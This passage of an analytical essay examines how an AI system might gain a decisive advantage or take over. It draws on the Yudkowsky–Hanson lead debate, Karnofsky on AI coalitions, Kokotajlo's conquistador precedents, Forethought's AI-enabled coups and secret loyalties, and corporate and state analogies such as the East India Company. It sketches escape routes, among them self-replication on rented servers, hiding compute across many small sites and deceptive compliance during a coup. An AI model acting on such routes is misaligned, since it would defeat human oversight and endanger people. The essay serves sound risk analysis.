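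### When does a short lead become decisive?

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools improved only a small part of his team's work, because a better way to edit text doesn't make anyone much better at having ideas. The team also got most of its technology from outside. If a team makes only 1 per cent of the progress it relies on, becoming 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by half a per cent. An AI that did nearly all of its own research would gain almost the full 50 per cent, and could use that gain to make the next improvement.

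Hanson was not persuaded, because economies already contain many things that improve one another. Better computers help engineers design better computers, for example, yet no computer company has taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that the engineers' brains stay the same. If the engineers ran on computers, a chip twice as fast would make them think twice as fast.

They also disagreed about how fast an AI might improve. Hanson took Yudkowsky to mean that an AI might become 10^20 times more capable within about a week. Yudkowsky said this was too much. He had in mind some years of ordinary development, then a hundredfold to millionfold improvement before the AI could build advanced molecular machines. He added that his argument would still hold if the rapid growth took two years.

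How much a lead is worth depends on this speed. If two developers follow the same path, the second L months behind the first, and capability doubles every d months, the first is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d).

Arbital gives the example of a two-month lead. If capability doubles every six months, the first developer's system is only about 1.3 times as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every week, the factor is about 400. If capability improves a millionfold over two years, a rate between these two, a two-month lead would make the system about three times as capable as its rival's, and a one-year lead would make it a thousand times as capable.

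An AI system three times as capable as each of ten rivals could not overpower the rest of the world if those rivals worked together, though one a thousand times as capable might. So even if Yudkowsky was right that an AI would improve itself quickly, it would need a long lead or extraordinarily fast growth to get that far ahead of everyone else.

The leading AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another within months, so their leads are probably closer to two months than to several years. A single test can make a lead look larger than it is. Only one model solved any problems in Epoch AI's first test on Erdős problems, but that does not show how long the other developers will need to catch up. However, outsiders mostly compare released models, so a company could have a larger lead with a model it has not released.

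Writing about computer copies of human brains, Hanson expected the first successful project to be at most about a year ahead. He thought its owners would start selling its services to earn money, even at the risk of leaking their methods. Today's AI companies do sell access to their models, which helps rivals catch up. This is only partly reassuring. Forethought warns that once AI systems do most AI research, the leading company could pull much further ahead. It might then earn more by keeping its best system for itself.

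The AI would also have to turn its lead into control before others caught up. A two-month lead is very short if the plan needs a new factory, however clever the design.

### Whose side would other AI systems take?

The objection that everyone will have AI assumes that other AI systems would help people to resist. Karnofsky doubts that they would. He argues that spreading AI systems among many companies and governments doesn't create a balance of power if the systems share goals that conflict with human ones and are willing to cooperate. A government would then be defending itself with systems that were waiting for a chance to change sides. He compares them to people before a revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks on the government and join in once they think they can win.

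If he is right, the attacker would be most of the world's AI systems, including those that run factories and drones, rather than 3 million instances of one model. People would also lose the help of those systems when they needed it most.

But this depends on AI systems cooperating to a degree that is hard to achieve. Copies of one model already fail to agree on which flag they are looking at when the group gets large, and systems from different developers have had different training, which could make agreement harder. If two such systems were competing for computing power, either might do better by warning its owners about the other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that hundreds of instances can work together without a manager, but one developer was testing all of them, and they could exchange messages freely.

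Karnofsky doesn't think people could avoid the danger just by running few AI systems, because anyone with enough computing power can turn one AI into many. A single system that escaped onto other people's servers might earn money, rent more servers and multiply, with little competition from other AI. If AI were more widespread, there would at least be more systems that could look for the escaped one.

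### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Even if AI systems don't cooperate with each other, the rest of the world may not act together. Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the idea that an AI would need more power than everyone else combined. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) describes three small European forces that defeated far larger opponents.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. Cortés made alliances with cities that resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage. He then defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him and added its survivors to his army. The Aztecs drove him out of the capital and killed many of his men, but he returned in 1521 and conquered it.

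Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He too captured the emperor, and ruled first through him and then through others. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons explain only part of the invaders' success. Afonso's enemies had guns too, sometimes more than he did. And Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment and trained them to use it. He guesses that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because Europeans had more experience of such conquests. An AI might similarly win with only moderately better technology if it were better at finding allies and exploiting its enemies' quarrels.

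Many historians put more weight on the allies themselves. According to Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors in the final attack on Tenochtitlan, so the Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the army or less. For Tlaxcala, the city that helped him most, the Spaniards were useful foreign help in a war against an old enemy. The small force won mainly by joining one side of a local war, and it took over from its allies afterwards.

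Disease also did much of the damage. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed the new emperor and many of his soldiers and commanders. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca ruler a few years before Pizarro arrived, and two of his sons then fought a civil war. When critics raised this, Kokotajlo accepted for a while that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew the concession after reading three long history books, and in a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said his overall opinion had not changed.

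Afonso is his best case, since neither plague nor civil war explains Afonso's victories. But Afonso only had to hold ports, which ships could supply and defend, and he failed to take Aden, so he never closed the route through the Red Sea. His victories are much weaker evidence that a small force can gain complete control over a large population.

Kokotajlo also chose successful conquerors as his examples. He argues that their success can't be a coincidence, because three of them came from one small region within a few decades. That is fair, but other expeditions from the same region failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that tried to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. To estimate an AI's chances, we would need to count such failures too.

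The conquests do show that an attacker can win without starting with more power than all its opponents. They also suggest that the people most useful to an AI might be those who think they are using it. The Tlaxcalans expected to be partners of the Spanish, who later broke their treaties with them. A government that let an AI direct its war against a neighbour might make the same mistake.

In other ways, an AI would face a harder task than the conquistadors did. The Incas seem to have known little or nothing about the conquest of Mexico. News of an AI attack on one country would reach every other government within minutes, and those governments could study Cortés's methods as easily as the AI could.

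### What states already hold

An AI that exists only as software depends on things that states control. Its computers are in some country, whose police or soldiers can enter the building. Its bank accounts and contracts have value only while banks and courts recognise them. It also needs a lot of electricity. If each chip takes about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 200,000 chips need 300 megawatts, about as much as a few hundred thousand homes. A building that uses so much power would be hard to hide, and a government could cut off its supply.

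Karnofsky thinks that a large population of AI systems would find ways around this. They might persuade, pay or threaten people into renting buildings for them, or make a company's servers appear to be doing the company's work while doing something else. It would also help to split up across many sites. If there were a hundred sites with 2,000 chips each, each site would need only three megawatts, which is not unusual for a factory, and could run up to 30,000 instances.

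Governments might also hesitate to switch off the data centres an AI runs on. If hospitals, banks and the army relied on the same data centres, a shutdown would hurt the country at once, while the danger from the AI might still be uncertain. Karnofsky expects that an AI with enough weapons and human allies could make attacking it as unattractive as attacking many small countries is today.

Still, such an AI would only have protected itself. Making other countries reluctant to attack a few sites is much easier than controlling those countries, with their armies, police forces and billions of people. Tax collectors and soldiers obey their governments partly because they accept the law, and an unfamiliar AI, however clever, can't quickly acquire that kind of authority over the internet.

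### Gaining power through an organisation

An AI might not have to overcome a state's advantages if it could work from inside the state. Similarly, the Spanish governed through a captive emperor, and the East India Company later ruled parts of India through local princes. People in power might themselves bring the AI into government. Forethought considers how a president, general or head of an AI company could use AI to seize power, and several of the methods it describes would put AI systems in control of a government's soldiers and officials.

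Even dictators currently need other people to fight, collect taxes and run the economy. If enough of these people refuse, the ruler falls. AI systems that can do their jobs would remove this check on rulers, particularly if the systems obeyed a single person. Forethought imagines a government that rushes to buy military robots because a rival country has them. The robots' makers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out.

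AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might tell the AI systems that do its research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on to the next, until one was used in the army's robots. No other person would need to know. The army's testers might miss the loyalty if they were less capable than the systems they tested.

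A third possibility is that a few people get exclusive access to the most capable systems. They could use these systems to plan a coup, design weapons without employing scientists who might report them, or hack into the army's existing robots. They wouldn't need to defeat the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the fight.

In all these cases a person starts the coup but may not be in control at the end. Forethought warns that an AI system with hidden goals might help with a coup and then take power for itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup would make such a takeover much easier, because the plotters would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it. The commenter accepted that if the AI took over a country and gave the power back, this would be some evidence that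 it did what its users wanted. But an AI that was waiting for a better opportunity might also give it back.

An AI that gained a government this way would control only one country. To have a decisive strategic advantage, it would need a lead over all the others. Forethought thinks that whoever seized the country with the most advanced AI might eventually gain such an advantage, since very rapid progress in AI could make that country dominant. Rival countries would have good reason to act before then, and several have nuclear weapons.

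Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers and never let one person command enough of it to stage a coup. That would also make it harder for an AI to take over, because controlling one supplier's robots would not give it the whole army. The protection would be weaker if the suppliers all used the same AI model to write their software.

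## What does the record of corporations and states show about superintelligence?

Like a superintelligence, corporations and states pursue goals with abilities that no single person has. Robert Miles describes the very different lessons people draw from this. Some conclude that corporations are as much of a threat as a hostile AI, and others that AI will do as much good as corporations have done. A third group hopes to control AI by the methods that already keep corporations in check.

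### Does the case for AI risk prove too much?

Grace takes the usual argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence and rewrites it as an argument about corporations. It goes roughly like this:

1. Corporations are likely to pursue goals, because doing so is profitable.
2. Their goals are likely to conflict badly with human ones. Nobody knows how to give a corporation exactly the goals that humanity would want. One that cared only about revenue might do well for a time, and then use its influence in ways that harm society.
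3. Corporations can do far more than any individual, so they will take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually gathering power.

If all this were true, corporations would probably bring about a future about as bad for humans as an empty universe, which hardly anybody expects. Grace accepts that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but people mostly keep those problems under control. An argument proves too much when the same reasoning also supports a conclusion that seems clearly false, which suggests that one of its premises is wrong or that it has left something out.

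Defenders of the original argument can answer that the people inside a corporation restrain it, or that corporations aren't clever or united enough to take over. Grace doesn't object to such answers, but she wants them included as a premise of the argument. Its defenders would then have to show that AI systems won't have the same limits. She doesn't claim to have shown that AI is safe.

Some people have compared superintelligence to corporations less carefully. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a BuzzFeed article that the superintelligence people fear sounds a lot like capitalism, because both pursue one goal and ignore everything else humans value. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepts the likeness in his reply on Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He writes that Facebook's staff all know people enjoy seeing their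 friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. A superintelligence might similarly understand what humans value and not care.

Alexander denies that the likeness between corporations and superintelligent AI makes fears about AI absurd. Stars work much like fusion power plants, but nobody concludes that engineers will never build a fusion power plant. Several of his readers thought he had missed Chiang's point, which was to warn about capitalism. If they are right, Chiang's article gives no reason to think that AI is safe.

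### Could anyone see a better strategy?

Grace's missing premise may be that corporations are not very good at achieving their goals. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent instrumentally efficient if no human can see a better strategy for its goals than the one it chooses. When a modern chess program makes a move that looks like a blunder, an ordinary player should assume that he has misunderstood the position. Every human should make the same assumption about an instrumentally efficient AI's choices, on every kind of problem.

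Corporations are clearly not superintelligences, as Arbital concludes. When a company fires its chief executive, its share price often rises at once, because investors had known for years that he was doing a bad job. And nobody can get the best imaginable design for a nuclear power station just by offering a corporation a good enough contract.

A commenter on the page replied that this threshold has little to do with safety. The commenter argued that an AI system could be both dangerous and very valuable while it is smarter than people in only some ways and still makes mistakes they can see, and that little changes when it becomes smarter in every way. The response was that we should expect efficiency from a system with enough cognitive power, and that efficiency separates such a system from much weaker things like corporations.

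The commenter's argument is stronger for early AI systems. Arbital itself says that chess programs far stronger than any human still made some real mistakes, so a system can be superhuman for years without being efficient. States have also killed millions of people while following strategies that their own generals thought foolish. An agent can therefore do enormous damage without being efficient, although efficiency would make an AI much harder to outwit.

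### What else makes corporations manageable?

Corporations depend on people who won't do everything that would benefit the company. Arbital gives the hypothetical example of a company that has a rival's chief executive assassinated. The company might profit, but much of the money would go to shareholders, while the managers who arranged the murder would risk prison. If instances of an AI shared a single goal, they would have no such private interests. They might still refuse on principle, as some agents in Anthropic's consultancy experiment did, but a refusal stops a project only if the one refusing is hard to replace.

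Corporations also react slowly, even though they can get a lot of work done. Miles thinks this slowness is a large part of why governments can control them, since even governments are sometimes fast enough to respond. AI systems already answer in seconds, whereas a board of directors meets every month or two. Speed helps much less with a plan that needs a new factory, because officials would have months to notice the construction.

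A company's strategy is usually limited by its leaders' ability to recognise a good one. An early AI system would share this limit if human managers had to approve its plans.

Corporations can't do much to improve their own intelligence, because it is mostly in human brains, which they can't redesign. Arbital points out that they neglect even cheap improvements. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* is more generous, counting organisations as intelligences with a lot of power to achieve their goals. Companies hire better people and buy better computers, but after a century of management research, none doubles its ability every year by reorganising itself. An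 AI that could rewrite its own software might improve that fast.

Finally, corporations have rivals of equal ability. A large company faces other large companies, governments, trading partners and a critical public, and everyone involved thinks at human speed. An AI system would also face rivals of roughly equal ability unless it had a long lead over other AI systems.

Most of these differences are matters of degree, and the first superhuman AI systems may be limited, as corporations are, by human managers, capable rivals and unexceptional strategic ability. If so, several years without a disaster would be reassuring about those systems, but would provide little evidence about later systems without these limits.

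Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that AI systems could keep growing more powerful, whereas corporations have no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity. Corporations contain few of the world's people (even Walmart employs only about one in 4,000), their members only partly share the same goals, and coordination is difficult. Jenner and Treutlein expect people to keep building more capable AI because they will keep wanting harder things done. If one party uses AI to place its election adverts, for example, the other party needs an even better AI to beat it. Jenner and Treutlein conclude that at some point a system would be able to overpower humanity, so their argument doesn't depend on the first AI cleverer than a person being able to take over.

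This does give Grace a difference between corporations, which have a ceiling, and AI systems, which have no known one. A commenter on Jenner and Treutlein's post objected that the power needed for a takeover would rise as well. A modern soldier is far more dangerous than one with a sword, and a small modern force could probably have beaten the Inca army. But no single soldier can take over even a small city today, because other people have modern weapons too. The reply was that AI would probably improve much faster than people's ability to control it. The record of corporations can't show whether that forecast is right.

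### Are states a better comparison?

The argument from corporations also depends on choosing corporations as the comparison for superintelligent AI. The governments of the United States and China have more staff, money and weapons than any company. If the greatest danger comes from the most powerful AI systems, those systems should be compared with the most powerful organisations, which are states.

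States have done far more harm than corporations. The Second World War killed at least 50 million people, and the famine that followed China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions by most estimates. States have also built thousands of nuclear weapons and have come close to using them by accident. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were coming. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm.

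Corporations have done less damage partly because states stop them. No government would let an oil company own nuclear missiles, and a government that saw a company becoming a rival would probably break it up. The good behaviour of corporations is therefore some evidence that people can live with powerful agents with strange goals when something stronger supervises them, but only weak evidence that such agents are harmless.

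Companies obey the law largely because the state can punish them, and a company run by a superintelligence might be able to resist punishment. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* overlooks this. It describes corporations as sociopaths that have nevertheless done a lot of good and mostly obey the law, and it expects machines that run corporations to behave the same way. It presents superintelligent governments as much more dangerous because governments make their own laws, but a company that could resist punishment would be just as dangerous.

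Grace could reply that her argument also applies to states. They are goal-directed and much stronger than any individual, and their goals often conflict with human welfare, yet humanity has survived. No state has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. This is fair about the past, but the record is short. A second state acquired nuclear weapons only in 1949. If the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since then, humanity would have had about a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one until now. Its survival so far is therefore compatible with an unacceptable level of risk.

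The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that peace between states might not carry over to AI. States keep the peace partly by deterrence, which only works if each side can hurt the other badly, and humans might have no way to hurt a vastly more powerful AI. They were answering a critic who had pointed out that states often have conflicting goals but don't inevitably destroy one another. They add that over thousands of years, states might well cause extinction too.

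Other AI systems could restore some balance. Suppose any advanced AI has a 50 per cent chance of sharing human goals. Humanity then has a 50 per cent chance of surviving if there is only one, but if there are many, about half of them should share human goals. In the simplest model that Cappelen and colleagues consider, the systems then bargain instead of fighting, and humans survive with about half of the world's resources. Most people would prefer that to an equal chance of keeping everything or dying out.

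Cappelen and colleagues don't put much weight on this model, because the systems might fight, the hostile ones might be able to kill people easily anyway, and the safe ones might be less capable. The model also assumes that the systems turn out safe or hostile independently of one another. If every developer trained its AI by the same flawed method, nearly all of them might turn out hostile, and having many would then be no better than having one.

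### The East India Company

At least one corporation came to rule a large part of the world. The English East India Company began as a trading business in 1600 and won control of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey in 1757. According to a Lowy Institute review of a book by the historian William Dalrymple, Bengali bankers had paid the Company more than £4 million to remove a ruler they disliked.

Eight years later, the Company made the defeated Mughal emperor, Shah Alam, replace his tax officials in Bengal, Bihar and Orissa with its own people, as Transcend's *The East India Company* recounts. The Company could now earn money in Bengal without selling anything, and it could use taxes to pay soldiers to conquer more land to tax. This closely resembles how an AI gradually gains control in the argument that Grace rewrote. At its peak the Company's army had more than 200,000 soldiers, twice as many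 as Britain's own forces, according to a Common Dreams report on an article that Dalrymple wrote in 2026.

Most of the East India Company's soldiers were Indian. *How the world's most powerful company was dismantled*, in DT Next, quotes Tolstoy's later remark that a commercial company had enslaved a nation of 200 million people. Based on that population, the Company had about one soldier for every thousand people. This weakens Jenner and Treutlein's point about numbers, because an organisation can rule far more people than it employs if it can pay some of them to control the rest.

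The East India Company came to govern much of India even though it made obvious mistakes and was nowhere near instrumentally efficient. It went bankrupt in 1772, after plunder and famine in Bengal, and the British government had to bail it out. In 1780 an Indian army destroyed one of its forces. According to the Lowy Institute's review, the Company would have lost completely if three Indian powers had kept their alliance together.

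Parliament was slow to restrain the East India Company, partly because many MPs profited from it. Common Dreams reports that about 40 per cent of MPs owned shares in the Company, and that more than a fifth of the Company's directors sat in Parliament at some point. The historian William Dalrymple told The Daily Beast that the Company sometimes seemed to be winning its struggle with the state, which it bribed to change the law and protect its monopolies. The Company lost this influence after the rebellion of 1857, which began among its own Indian soldiers. The government feared that the Company's greed would lose Britain its most valuable colony. In 1858 Parliament transferred the Company's territory and army to the Crown, and the Company closed less than twenty years later.

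Parliament could do this without fighting the Company's army. The directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where courts and police could reach them. The Company's right to exist came from a charter that Parliament could end, and its British officers were unlikely to fight their own country. An AI system would be this easy to remove only if the law could reach its computers and owners, and if the soldiers or robots protecting it would obey a government rather than the AI.

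States can master corporations, as Dalrymple concludes, but in this case it took a century. A stronger organisation restrains a weaker one for its own reasons, and Parliament acted mainly to save an empire. The people of Bengal had little say over the Company or its replacement, and British rule in India lasted until 1947.

Dalrymple also thinks today's technology companies are in many ways as powerful as the East India Company was. Investors value the chip maker Nvidia, which has some 42,000 employees, at over $5 trillion, roughly what Germany produces in a year. This comparison exaggerates Nvidia's power, because a company's market value reflects all the profits investors expect it to make in future, while a country's output is for a single year. Nvidia also can't tax or conscript anyone. In an earlier passage quoted in The New York Times, Dalrymple called modern corporations "tame beasts"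 compared with the armed East India Company.

### Which checks would bind an AI?

The things that restrain companies and states would restrain an AI system only under certain conditions.

| Check | How it restrains organisations | When it would restrain an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Courts fine companies and imprison managers | Its owners are liable, and police can reach its computers |
| Competition | Rivals take customers, and armies deter one another | Other systems are nearly as capable and don't side with it |
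| Dissent by members | People refuse orders, leak plans or resign | Some instances would refuse, and it can't easily replace them |
| Dependence on staff | A strike or mutiny stops the work | It needs people to supply power, repair machines or fight |
| Dependence on customers | People stop buying | It needs the income, and people can buy elsewhere |

Law and competition give organisations reasons to behave well. Grace thinks incentives can make up for much bad character, and that even very evil people usually avoid doing anything too objectionable because it isn't in their interest. She expects incentives to work for a smaller range of goals when the agent is more capable. A fine or shutdown can deter an AI only if it expects the authorities to catch it and to be able to enforce the penalty.

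The first superintelligent AIs may depend heavily on customers. The Edge essay predicts that they will need so much expensive equipment and electricity that they will have to earn money to survive. But an AI could stop depending on customers without becoming any cleverer. Once the East India Company collected taxes in Bengal, it received money from people there whether or not they liked its goods. Similarly, an AI that a government funded through taxes would not need customers.

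The checks also support one another. Laws work only if police officers enforce them, and a leaked plan is useful only if a court, a rival or the public can act on it. The Company's Indian rivals failed to stop it, but its soldiers rebelled and Parliament still had power over its directors. An AI that escaped the law and also needed no staff would be much harder to stop than one that escaped only one of these checks.

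Dissent within organisations could disappear long before anyone builds a superintelligence. A dictator could use AI to replace soldiers who might refuse orders, and a chemical company could use it to replace the engineers, accountants and drivers who might tell a newspaper about a leak.
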